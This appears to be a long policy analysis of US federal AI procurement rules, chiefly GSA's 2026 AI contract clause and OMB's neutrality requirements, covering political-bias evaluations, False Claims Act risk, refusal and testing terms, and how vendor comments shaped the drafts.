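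The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models, OpenAI's newest at the time, scored about 30 percent lower. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics, so it is little help in predicting how a government chatbot that answers immigration questions all day would perform. The main test covered US English and excluded answers that rely on web search. Even the sample answers that OpenAI's researchers wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a contract could not reasonably require a score of zero.

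Anthropic tested its Claude models and several competitors for political even-handedness, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides. A pair might ask for one essay defending stricter gun laws and another defending looser ones. The automated test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*, and AI graders checked whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 scored lower, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*. The models ran under different settings, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

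The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people differ, while Claude failed the pair because that answer had not done what the user asked. A vendor and an agency could disagree over transcripts in the same way, and to prevent this a contract would have to name the grader as well as the questions.

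Paired tests also measure equal treatment, not truth, so a model that wrote two equally inaccurate essays could pass. Hickok and other campaigners complained to OMB that Grok had repeated Holocaust denial talking points and asserted a "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok 4's good score doesn't contradict those complaints. Tests of truthfulness need questions with known answers, which are easy to write for dates and statistics but much harder for contested history.

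*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), a study from outside the companies, reported less favorable results. It compared models' predictions of votes in national parliaments with how parties had actually voted. Leading models consistently came out left-leaning or centrist and showed clear negative bias toward right-conservative parties. These findings are compatible with the developers' results, because a model that leans left when it has to pick a side may still describe both sides fairly when asked to explain an issue. OMB has not specified whether it judges neutrality by the sides a model picks or by how it explains issues. The Energy Department's phrase "default behavior" suggests the latter, since few officials ask a chatbot how to vote.

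Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged that experts have not agreed on what political bias is or how to measure it. An agency could create an enforceable term by specifying the questions, the grader and the pass mark in the contract, but that term would in effect require only a passing score on that one test.

These tests are hard to attribute to the order. Anthropic had reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order, though Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

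### When a false statement becomes a false claim

OMB told agencies to label their document requests as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". It said the label is meant to support terminating the contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Energy Department put the same label on the principles themselves and made compliance a condition of payment.

The label is also relevant to the False Claims Act, which O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) describes as a quasi-penal statute against knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the federal government. The act applies to subcontractors as well as companies that deal with the government directly, and the government can recover three times its losses. The government typically has to show that a statement was false, that the company knew this or recklessly disregarded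 the truth, and that the falsehood was material to payment.

A vendor would face the most risk if its system card reported a bias evaluation that it had never run, or left out unfavorable results. Investigators could check the card against the company's records without having to define neutrality. Simply stating that "our model is ideologically neutral" carries much less risk. There are several defensible ways to measure neutrality, and a vendor can usually point to one that its model passes, so the statement is hard to prove false and even harder to prove knowingly false. A single slanted answer from the model would not prove that the statement was false or that the vendor knew it was.

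The difficult case is a vendor that keeps billing under a clause like the Energy Department's without disclosing that its own tests repeatedly show the model favoring one party. The government could argue that each invoice implied compliance. User complaints would strengthen that argument, and Lee warns contractors that False Claims Act exposure grows when federal users are reporting violations. Complaints sent to the feedback inbox on OMB's list could provide dated evidence of what the vendor knew.

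In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment in a contract does not by itself make a falsehood about it material. If the government knows of a violation and still pays in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that collects complaints about slanted answers and keeps paying therefore weakens any later case. A reseller that passes on a developer's false card in good faith has a further defense because it has not knowingly lied, though the developer might still be liable.

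### The dispute over the policy

Supporters can argue that the government is acting as a customer. Trump's order states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how private AI models work, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Public agencies serve people of every party, and an official who relies on a model's summary may not notice what it left out. The burden on vendors is also fairly light. Crowell & Moring stressed that OMB's memo bans no particular model and only requires agencies to demand information. But the firm also called it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because of how much the government buys.

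Civil liberties groups object that the standard is too vague to be safe. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and three other groups urged GSA to remove the principles from its draft AI clause. They argued that nobody had explained how a developer should implement or measure "objectivity", and that a government free to choose its own benchmarks could pressure developers to suit the politics of whichever administration is in office. The order addresses part of this objection by telling OMB to avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude, but undefined terms also give officials latitude. Under the order's definition of DEI, one official might fault a model for explaining research on unconscious bias in hiring, while another might fault it for omitting that research.

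The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, told GSA that companies that supply or integrate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). OMB's allowance for resellers partly addresses this objection, but the Energy Department's clause does not. GSA's final clause includes changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

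Hickok, who runs policy at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks OMB asked for too little. She objects that vendors evaluate their own models, that user complaints go mostly to the vendor, and that the words "to the extent practicable" let existing contracts avoid the requirements. The first two criticisms are only partly right. OMB wrote M-26-04 as a complement to M-25-22, which still requires agencies to secure the right to evaluate AI independently under new contracts, and agencies must set up their own way for employees to report violations. Members of the public have no equivalent right to complain to the government. Her third criticism is stronger, because most leading developers had signed agreements before OMB issued the memo. xAI's agreement, signed in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency, runs for 18 months.

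Hickok's strongest criticism is about enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", and that models promoting antisemitic conspiracy theories would be subject to the procurement restrictions. When Hickok wrote in March 2026, the administration had not imposed any of these consequences on Grok and was expanding its use.

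## GSA's AI clause in force since October 2026

OMB left agencies to write their own contract terms, but GSA has written a single clause for AI sold through its contracts. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's acquisition regulation and took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA released the text on September 28 by adding it to the class-deviation memo from Koses, its senior procurement executive. The memo covers all of GSA's own contracting, so an agency that signs a separate contract with a developer does not have to use the clause.

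GSA does not plan to publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new wording. Koses encouraged the public to make one with AI tools, and told GSA's contracting staff to ask the agency's in-house chatbot their first questions about the new text.

### When the clause applies

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is "a material feature" and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agentic systems (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and document or productivity tools among the covered products. The last category could include ordinary office software with a writing assistant, if the assistant counts as a material feature.

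The clause is also self-deleting, meaning it can be in a contract and have no effect. It does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, though Will reported that a contracting officer can still bring such tools under the clause by identifying them. It also does not apply when the government does not require a product's language model, does not access it and does not use it to process government data.

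GSA's building maintenance software, for example, came with a chatbot that nobody had asked for. The clause would have no effect until an employee asked the chatbot about, say, a broken boiler. It would then presumably apply, perhaps without the vendor or the contracting officer noticing. GSA probably did not intend to let a vendor delete the clause just because the government never required the chatbot, since that would leave out the tools that agencies acquire by accident.

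Government data includes more than the text of questions and answers. GSA added a category called government usage context, for records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, a vendor's logs might show that a military office tripled its questions about one foreign port in a week. That increase might be revealing even if none of the questions were secret.

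### Schedule Refresh 34 and older contracts

GSA updates the Multiple Award Schedule in numbered refreshes. A refresh amends the solicitation, which sets the terms for companies seeking a new Schedule contract. GSA changes existing contracts through a mass modification, an amendment that each vendor must accept. GSA says that if vendors don't accept one modification before the next refresh, their next amendment will combine the changes from both.

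In October 2026, GSA planned to put the AI clause into Refresh 34 on November 6, according to Wiley's alert. Whether GSA kept to that date is unconfirmed. Even if it did, the refresh alone would not have put the clause into existing contracts, because vendors get time to accept the modification. GSA's *Administrative Notice for MAS Refresh 19 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2023) gave them 90 days and warned that vendors who missed the deadline could lose access to GSA's online tools or face cancellation. In June 2026, vendors had 30 days, according to iQuasar's *GSA Releases Advance Notice for MAS Refresh 32 and Upcoming Mass Modification*. If GSA sent the AI modification on November 6 and allowed 30 to 90 days, the deadline would fall between December 6, 2026, and February 4, 2027.

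Vendors may also try to negotiate before accepting. The law firm Bradley (2026) wrote of the March draft that the two sides could agree to revise certain provisions, including those on intellectual property and data. It warned that a company that accepted the terms without analyzing them had probably given up that chance. Two vendors on the same Schedule could therefore have somewhat different versions of the clause.

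Even after a vendor accepts the clause, its existing orders may not change. iQuasar, a consultancy for government contractors, explained that most of the changes in Refresh 32 applied only to orders that agencies placed after the effective date. One change, which implemented an executive order, also applied to existing orders. If GSA treats the AI clause like most of those changes, an agency that ordered a chatbot in September 2026 would have to amend that order or place a new one to get the clause's protections.

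### Factual accuracy and the government's own tests

The contractor must make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty when responding to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis". If a claims officer asks a chatbot to draft a denial letter and it cites a regulation that does not exist, the vendor could argue that the officer asked for a draft, not information, so these duties did not apply. The better answer is that a denial letter depends on factual analysis, but GSA could have avoided the argument by covering factual statements in any output.

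GSA removed the June draft's ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. The clause also no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA removed most references to the principles but still requires contractors to provide documentation and testing methods tied to them on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that GSA had limited room to change this because the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles.

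The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Zava (2026) explained in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can run these tests on the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. Testing the deployed system matters because a poorly written system prompt can make an otherwise well-behaved model behave badly. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for these tests.

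The clause gives the government the right to test a model but sets no passing score, so an agency can suspend use of the model over any result it dislikes. But to terminate for cause and recover money, the agency must connect the result to something the contractor promised, and the contractor never promised a particular score.

"Unsolicited ideological content" is the vaguest item on the list. If a user asks for a summary of a federal housing program and the model adds a paragraph on the history of racial exclusion in mortgage lending, one official could call the paragraph unsolicited ideology, and another could call it background that an accurate summary needs. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test for bias, but she did not know what this phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject vendors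 over content they had decided was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor" under the accuracy term, though he thought the drafts had left more room for this.

### The license and refusals

Language models refuse some requests because their developers trained them to, and others because an operator's instructions or filters block them. A government customer may want fewer refusals than the public gets. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use a system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have stopped the system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

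GSA narrowed the license in June. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the new version gives the government the right to operate and access the model through agreed methods, let authorized employees and contractors use it, and integrate it with government systems as necessary. Will and Zava both described the final text in detail, and neither mentions a return to the March license or a limit on refusals. If the June license survived, a vendor can sell the government a model that declines some lawful requests.

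Other parts of the clause could still limit refusals indirectly. A poison control office that asks for the lethal dose of a drug is seeking factual information, and a vendor whose model always declines such questions might struggle to show that it had made reasonable efforts to answer them. The clause also overrides vendor policies that conflict with it. But a usage policy conflicts only if it takes away a right the clause gives the government, so a license limited to agreed methods leaves more room for usage policies than a license for any lawful purpose would.

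### Changes, violations and security incidents

Zava pointed out that contractors have seven days to report a change that worsens a model's bias, guardrails or performance, counted from the day they identify the change, so users may encounter the new behavior before the notice arrives. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, explain how the contractor evaluated it, and report any negative effects the contractor found.

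A vendor that tests every update for weaker refusals will find more to report than one that tests only for speed and accuracy. An agency could therefore use its order to specify which tests the vendor must run on each new version.

The clause sets no numerical threshold for "material" or "materially" when it describes a reportable change. GSA's June draft defined "material change", according to Wiley's earlier alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The trade group ACT (2026) objected to the draft's "absolute" wording on such changes and asked GSA to replace it. A definition can list the kinds of change that count, such as a new model or provider, without specifying how much worse the answers must get. If a model gives one more unsafe answer in every thousand, a vendor could call the difference noise, but an agency that handles a million requests a year would expect a thousand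 more unsafe answers.

The notice terms also cover only changes that make a model worse. If an update makes a model refuse more often, the vendor has to report it only if the extra refusals degrade performance. Developers tend to describe such refusals as safety improvements, so a vendor may tell an agency when a model becomes too permissive but not when it becomes useless for part of the agency's work.

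A separate 72-hour deadline applies when the contractor materially violates the clause, even if the model is working perfectly. For example, if a reseller discovered that it had never passed the clause on to a company that handles claim files, it would have to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours.

The June draft also required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts, and Will does not list this rule among GSA's later changes. If an intruder copies an agency's chat logs, the rule applies even if the contractor has followed the clause and the model has not changed. Because the deadlines are similar, a hurried compliance office could confuse this duty with the duty to report noncompliance, and report a data theft but forget to report a missing subcontract term.

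### Access to a replacement model

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also provide the successor's documentation. An agency can use this time to ask both models the same questions and compare their answers, failures and cost.

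Developers choose their own version numbers, so the distinction between major and minor versions gives the vendor some control over how long the test lasts. A developer that calls its new model 5.1 instead of 6 could halve the agency's time, even if the new model behaves very differently from the old one. The agency can use that time to compare the models and can stop using the service if it dislikes the new one, but it cannot make the vendor keep the old one running.

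A reseller often learns about a model's retirement from the developer and cannot delay it. In that case, it must notify the agency within five business days of the developer's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava gives a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. A reseller that used its full five business days would have told its customers on October 7, leaving them 54 days. An agency that had relied on Sonnet 4.5's score for political even-handedness would have needed a new score for Sonnet 5.5.

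The agency can also lose its testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and API, which customers use to test models, to shut down on the same day as Sonnet 4.5's retirement.

### Records and deletion

A language model working as an agent may search several databases, pass part of the task to another model and send a step to a person for approval, yet its final answer may show little of this. The clause requires the contractor to provide a summary of such steps through a documented programming interface, to the extent that the system performs and records them. The summary covers intermediate actions, sources retrieved, the model chosen for each request and any access by human reviewers.

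The record of model choices could help an agency enforce the other terms. Some services send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, under a single product name. If the vendor sends more questions to the cheap model to save money, the answers can get worse even though the vendor hasn't replaced either model. The record could show when the change happened. Zava quotes the clause's warning that a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a required capability does not exist when GSA awards the contract, the contractor may offer an interim substitute and make best efforts to develop the capability.

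When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, and document the deletion in writing. This includes backups and the weights of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training to adapt them to one customer's work. Deleting a fine-tuned model protects the agency's data but also destroys the version an investigator would need to reproduce a bad answer. An agency that expects a dispute can prevent this by directing the contractor in writing to keep the material.

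### Subcontractors and open models

GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data, and its flowdown rule reflects that purpose. The prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the purchase, but GSA counts a firm as a subcontractor only if the firm itself processes, transmits or handles that data. According to Will, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had urged this approach over the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

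This makes sense for privacy, since a company that never receives an agency's files cannot leak them. It works less well for the behavioral terms, because a model's behavior depends heavily on the company that trained it. If an agency's chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the clause applies to the developer because it handles the data. If a cloud company runs a copy of the model and the developer never sees the agency's requests, the developer seems to fall outside the definition and so has no duties under the clause. The cloud company is then responsible for the behavior of a model it may be unable to retrain.

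The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors. According to Wiley's alert, the contractor shows compliance through its subcontract terms, written attestations from subcontractors and records of its checks. These documents can show that a reseller asked the developer about the model's accuracy, but not that the developer's answers were correct.

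GSA divides publicly downloadable models into fully open and open-weight models. A fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and training data available for public inspection. An open-weight model has public weights but comes without the training code and data. Prime contractors do not have to pass down the clause's requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control for fully open models or open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models, which include most of the best-known downloadable models because their developers keep the training data private.

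The exception does not remove the prime contractor's own duties on accuracy and notice. A contractor that runs a downloaded model may find these duties easier to meet, since the weights change only when the contractor replaces them, on a date it chooses.

### A replacement on a $2 million order

Suppose the benefits agency has placed a one-year, $2 million order for its claims chatbot. The seller is the model's developer, and the contract includes the clause. On April 1, 2027, the developer plans to replace the model with a new major version that refuses requests less often. The figures here are hypothetical.

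The agency tests both versions on 100 proper requests, such as summarizing the medical evidence in a file, and 100 requests the chatbot should refuse, such as finding the home address of an employee's former spouse. The old model refuses 30 of the proper requests and answers 5 of the improper ones. The new model refuses 5 and answers 20.

The vendor can truthfully report an improvement because total errors have fallen from 35 to 25, but the agency can reply that the model now answers four times as many improper requests. The agency has the better argument, since the clause treats weaker guardrails and worse performance as separate reasons for notice, and a gain in one does not obviously cancel a loss in the other. The vendor is still the first to judge whether 15 more bad answers in 100 make the change material.

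The table follows the deadlines if the vendor's own testers find the same weakness on March 5.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The vendor opens the new version for testing alongside the old one | 30 calendar days before replacement, with reasonable efforts |
| March 5 | The vendor's testers identify the weaker guardrails | The seven-day period begins |
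| March 12 | The vendor's notice is due | Seven calendar days after identification |
| March 15 | The vendor must report its own lapse, if it sent no notice and this was a material violation | 72 hours after the missed deadline |
| April 1 | The vendor switches off the old model | The vendor's schedule |

The vendor could dispute the March 12 deadline by arguing that nothing changes for the government until the new model goes live on April 1. The notice would then be due by April 8, when staff would have used the weaker model for a week. The agency would argue that the vendor identified the change on March 5, and that the testing period is much less useful if the vendor can withhold known problems until testing ends.

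The missed notice may start the 72-hour period, but the less cautious model alone does not, because the clause sets no minimum refusal rate. If the chatbot also gives someone's address to an employee with no right to see it, the agency may have a privacy or security incident to handle under separate rules.

Once the agency knows about the weakness, it can accept the new model, add a filter or stricter instructions, or suspend use. It can suspend use on April 1 or any other day, without waiting for the vendor's notice. The order costs about $38,500 a week, so a four-week suspension wastes about $154,000 if the agency has paid in advance and gets no refund.

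The agency can end the order by terminating for convenience, but the clause's rule on decommissioning costs applies only after a termination for cause. A vendor that sent its notice on time and offered the new model for testing may not have breached any obligation. If the vendor hid the test results, the agency has a much stronger case for terminating for cause, but it must still show that the change was material and that the failure to report it justified ending the order.

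If the agency succeeds, the vendor's liability for decommissioning is capped at 25 percent of the $2 million order, which is $500,000. If shutting down the chatbot and moving the work elsewhere costs $300,000, the vendor owes at most $300,000. If it costs $800,000, the agency pays at least $300,000 itself. The two sides might also disagree about the size of the order. If the $2 million consisted of a $1 million first year and a $1 million option that the agency had not yet exercised, the vendor would probably argue for a cap of $250,000.

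If a reseller had signed the contract instead, it would have had five business days to pass on the developer's retirement notice, and it might have had no test results of its own to disclose. The agency's claim for up to $500,000 would have been against the reseller. If the reseller kept 5 percent of the order, it would have earned $100,000 on the sale, and it could have recovered any amount above that from the developer only if their contract allowed it.

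## How vendors and critics changed GSA's clause

GSA wrote three versions of its AI clause in 2026, and companies and civil liberties groups commented on the first two. The agency rewrote or dropped many of the terms they criticized. Comparing the drafts with the comments gives some idea of how far a central buyer can dictate terms to its AI vendors.

### The March draft

GSA published its first draft on March 6, shortly after the government publicly broke with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presented the draft against that background. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA dated the first draft to January, so the agency may have started writing it before the break.

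The draft included a license for any lawful government purpose and banned refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that the ban did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. The ban therefore covered refusals that came from a filter, a system prompt or a usage policy, but probably not those a developer had trained into the model.

The draft also prohibited foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. It required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles. The government could test a system at any time with benchmarks it did not have to disclose, and a vendor that lost its contract for violating the principles owed uncapped decommissioning costs. The prime contractor was responsible for the conduct of every "service provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided,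 operated or licensed the AI, even if that company had signed nothing. This would have made small resellers responsible for the conduct of much larger developers.

The two sides could revise some of these terms in an individual order, including the license, but not the ban on foreign AI or the Unbiased AI terms. A developer in a strong bargaining position might therefore have regained its right to refuse some requests, one order at a time. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* said the draft departed from GSA's roughly decade-long effort to match commercial software terms.

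### Postponement and a second draft

GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments. After companies asked for more time, it moved the deadline from March 20 to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It also held the clause back from Refresh 31 of the Multiple Award Schedule.

In April, Bradley told contractors that the debate about the clause was largely over. The firm expected GSA to put the clause into Refresh 32 and give existing Schedule holders 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. GSA had the power to do that, but on June 17 it instead published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It later scheduled the clause for Refresh 34. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), cited "the complexity of the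 issue" as the reason for seeking comments before acting.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compared the two drafts. GSA had removed the ban on refusals and limited the license to the work defined in each contract or order. The revised draft told contractors to "maximize the use of" models under US control instead of banning foreign AI. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to a purchase. Crowell noted that it also let contractors keep source code, model weights and trade secrets to themselves.

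Other changes went against the vendors. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor now had to "ensure" compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles. The clause would apply to all GSA contracts, while the March draft had covered only the Schedules. The parties could also no longer agree to revise terms in each order. GSA had renamed the clause to emphasize safeguarding data, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) still listed "ethical artificial intelligence (AI) development" among the clause's subjects.

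### What the commenters asked for

GSA held a listening session in Washington on July 14. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the draft had improved but needed further changes. GSA had received more than 75 written comments by the August 3 deadline.

Companies disagreed about who should be responsible for a model. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to the clause for models it does not control, Will reported. It urged GSA to withdraw the proposal and argued that the agency lacked independent authority to make a government-wide rule. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers, because companies that build on a model cannot "flow up"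 requirements to its developer.

Nvidia, which publishes downloadable models, objected to placing the duties on publishers that might never receive government data. It warned that the flowdown rules would shut open models out of government contracts because their publishers could not carry out the duties. Microsoft also raised concerns about open and third-party models. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for federal contractors, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase in the clause (PSC, 2026).

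GSA could not satisfy both the platforms and the publishers, because excusing both would have left an agency using an open model on somebody else's platform with no company to hold responsible for the model's behavior.

The commenters were closer to agreement on the Unbiased AI Principles. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the words "must be truthful" because every current language model makes factual errors, and asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. It also argued that a company could configure a model exactly as the clause required and still be liable for a slant in the underlying model. The Coalition wanted contractors to be liable only for problems connected to something they did or failed to do.

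The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026), which represents small software companies, focused on the undisclosed benchmarks. The June draft required the government to explain its methods only when it was moving to terminate a contract, and it set no minimum time for the vendor to fix the problem. ACT accepted that publishing the exact tests would encourage companies to build models that passed them and did little else. It asked instead for a general description of the benchmarks at signing, which the government could not change later. It warned that an official unhappy with a company's negotiating position might otherwise change the test, and cited the Anthropic dispute.

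EPIC and the other civil liberties groups also wanted the principles removed, but they worried about political pressure on what models say, while the trade groups worried mostly about liability and cost.

Some comments concerned drafting faults. ACT pointed out that the exemption for common commercial products might free ChatGPT from the clause, because so many people use it, but still leave a little-known medical model covered. The Coalition feared that contracting officers would add the clause as a precaution, even where a contractor's staff only used AI to help draft a report. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, proposed a three-part test for deciding which usage records to protect, based on whether a record was tied to the government's use, whether it revealed how the government operates, and whether several records together could reveal this even if no single one did.

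### The three versions compared

The table shows how the main provisions changed. It relies on GSA's March text, the comparison by Pullin and colleagues, and accounts of the final clause by Will and in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA also made some terms stricter, which the table marks as tightened.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
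| License for any lawful purpose; ban on policy-based refusals | Included | **Dropped** | Neither account reports a return |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | **Tightened**: contractor must "ensure" it | **Softened**: "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts"; DEI named as a dogma | **Tightened**: contractor must "ensure" it; DEI example removed | **Dropped** as a stated duty; related documents still due on request |
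| Government's own tests | Any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | **Softened**: disclosure if the government acts against the vendor | Right to test **kept**, on factors the government chooses |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | **Kept** | **Tightened**: at any time |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | **Softened**: "maximize" US-controlled models | **Softened**: flowdown exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
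| Other companies in the supply chain | Prime contractor answers for all of them | **Softened**: due diligence, with separate flowdown duties for four roles | **Softened**: flowdown only to firms that handle government data |
| Contractor's internal use of AI | Covered | **Softened**: covered if government data goes through a language model | **Dropped**, unless the contracting officer identifies the tool |
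| Decommissioning costs | No cap | **Softened**: written notice first, and a cap the contracting officer sets | **Softened**: cap of 25% of the order |
| Notice of worse behavior | Seven days | **Kept** | **Kept** |

How much the truthfulness duty changed depends on which version the final wording is compared with. It is clearly weaker than June's but close to March's, since "reasonable efforts" differs little from "commercial efforts". Vendors spent much of the summer removing a requirement that GSA had added in the spring.

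### Which changes match a comment

Tillipman's test is the proposal closest to the final clause. As Will pointed out, the clause's definition of government usage context relies on nearly the same questions she had proposed. The flowdown rule matches Nvidia's request that duties follow the data.

Several smaller changes match the Coalition's comments. The Coalition had asked GSA to protect material that a contractor develops independently after signing, and the final definition of the contractor's "background data" includes it. The June draft required a report within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence". The Coalition asked GSA to delete or narrow this duty, and GSA limited it to material violations. GSA also excluded most internal use of AI, as the Coalition had wanted.

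A match between a comment and a revision does not prove that the comment caused the revision. The Business Software Alliance asked for an efforts standard too, and GSA's own lawyers could have recognized on their own that no model is always truthful. The evidence is stronger when a commenter proposed a specific test or distinction that GSA then adopted.

Some changes have no obvious source in the comments. Vendors had no reason to ask for June's stricter "ensure" wording, or for a right to suspend use at any time. In its public statement, GSA does not explain why it set the liability cap at 25 percent. GSA may have removed DEI as an example for reasons unrelated to the comments, since OMB had already left it out of its December 2025 memo.

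The Coalition and the Business Software Alliance both asked GSA to widen the exemption for commercial products. The final clause instead expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. This wording also fixes the problem ACT found, because a product's popularity no longer helps exempt it.

GSA did not grant other requests. The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, although the Coalition had wanted it to override only terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. The government can still choose what its tests measure. The exception from passing down foreign-control requirements covers fully open models but not open-weight ones. Palantir had demanded that GSA withdraw the clause, but GSA kept it.

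### Concession or correction

GSA may have backed down because it needed the vendors, or it may have corrected its terms after people with more experience of the technology explained that nobody could carry them out.

GSA's removal of the license is the best evidence that it gave way. Pullin and colleagues, whose firm had flagged the license and the ban on refusals in March as major practical concerns for contractors, found both gone in June. The license would have reduced developers' control over how the government used their models. But a developer that controls its own filters and usage policies could relax them for one customer, and the March draft did not require retraining. The license was unworkable for resellers, because they could not have relaxed a developer's policies. GSA could have exempted resellers and kept the license for developers that sold to it directly, but it dropped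 the license for everyone.

The change to the truthfulness duty looks more like a correction. If every false answer is a breach, every vendor is in breach soon after the contract begins, and officials must either ignore the term or choose which vendors to punish. Neither would make the answers more accurate. Dropping the guarantee of truthful answers did weaken the government's position, since a failure of effort is harder to prove than a false answer, but the guarantee was worth little because no vendor could honestly give it.

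GSA also had its own reasons to drop the ban on foreign components. The Business Software Alliance argued that companies often cannot trace the origin of every part of a model, because developers routinely build new models from older ones. A strict ban could have excluded American companies that had used any foreign open-source software, leaving agencies with fewer products to choose from.

The neutrality duty fits both explanations. Vendors wanted it removed, and so did civil liberties groups that had no commercial stake. Tillipman said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

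The liability cap is plainly a concession, since vendors could have complied with uncapped liability even if they disliked it. The cap may have cost the government little. ACT had argued that companies would raise their prices to cover the risk of sudden termination, and a known maximum liability gives them less reason to do so.

A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was using feedback to cut duplicated paperwork, make definitions and duties clearer, and "improve commercial workability". That explanation does not settle the matter, since a term can be commercially unworkable either because no company can perform it or because the companies GSA wants would rather not sell on that basis. The second possibility was real, since some commenters warned that they might have to seek government business outside GSA.

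GSA corrected the worst drafting but also gave up terms it could have enforced. It compromised most on promises about how a model behaves and on what a vendor would owe after a failure. It kept the right to test, the notice of worse behavior and the right to stop using a product. That is sensible for a buyer that can stop using a model but cannot easily make the developer change it. The vendors' disagreements also helped GSA, because it could accept Nvidia's rule on flowdown and leave Palantir's main complaint largely unanswered.

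### Reactions to the final text

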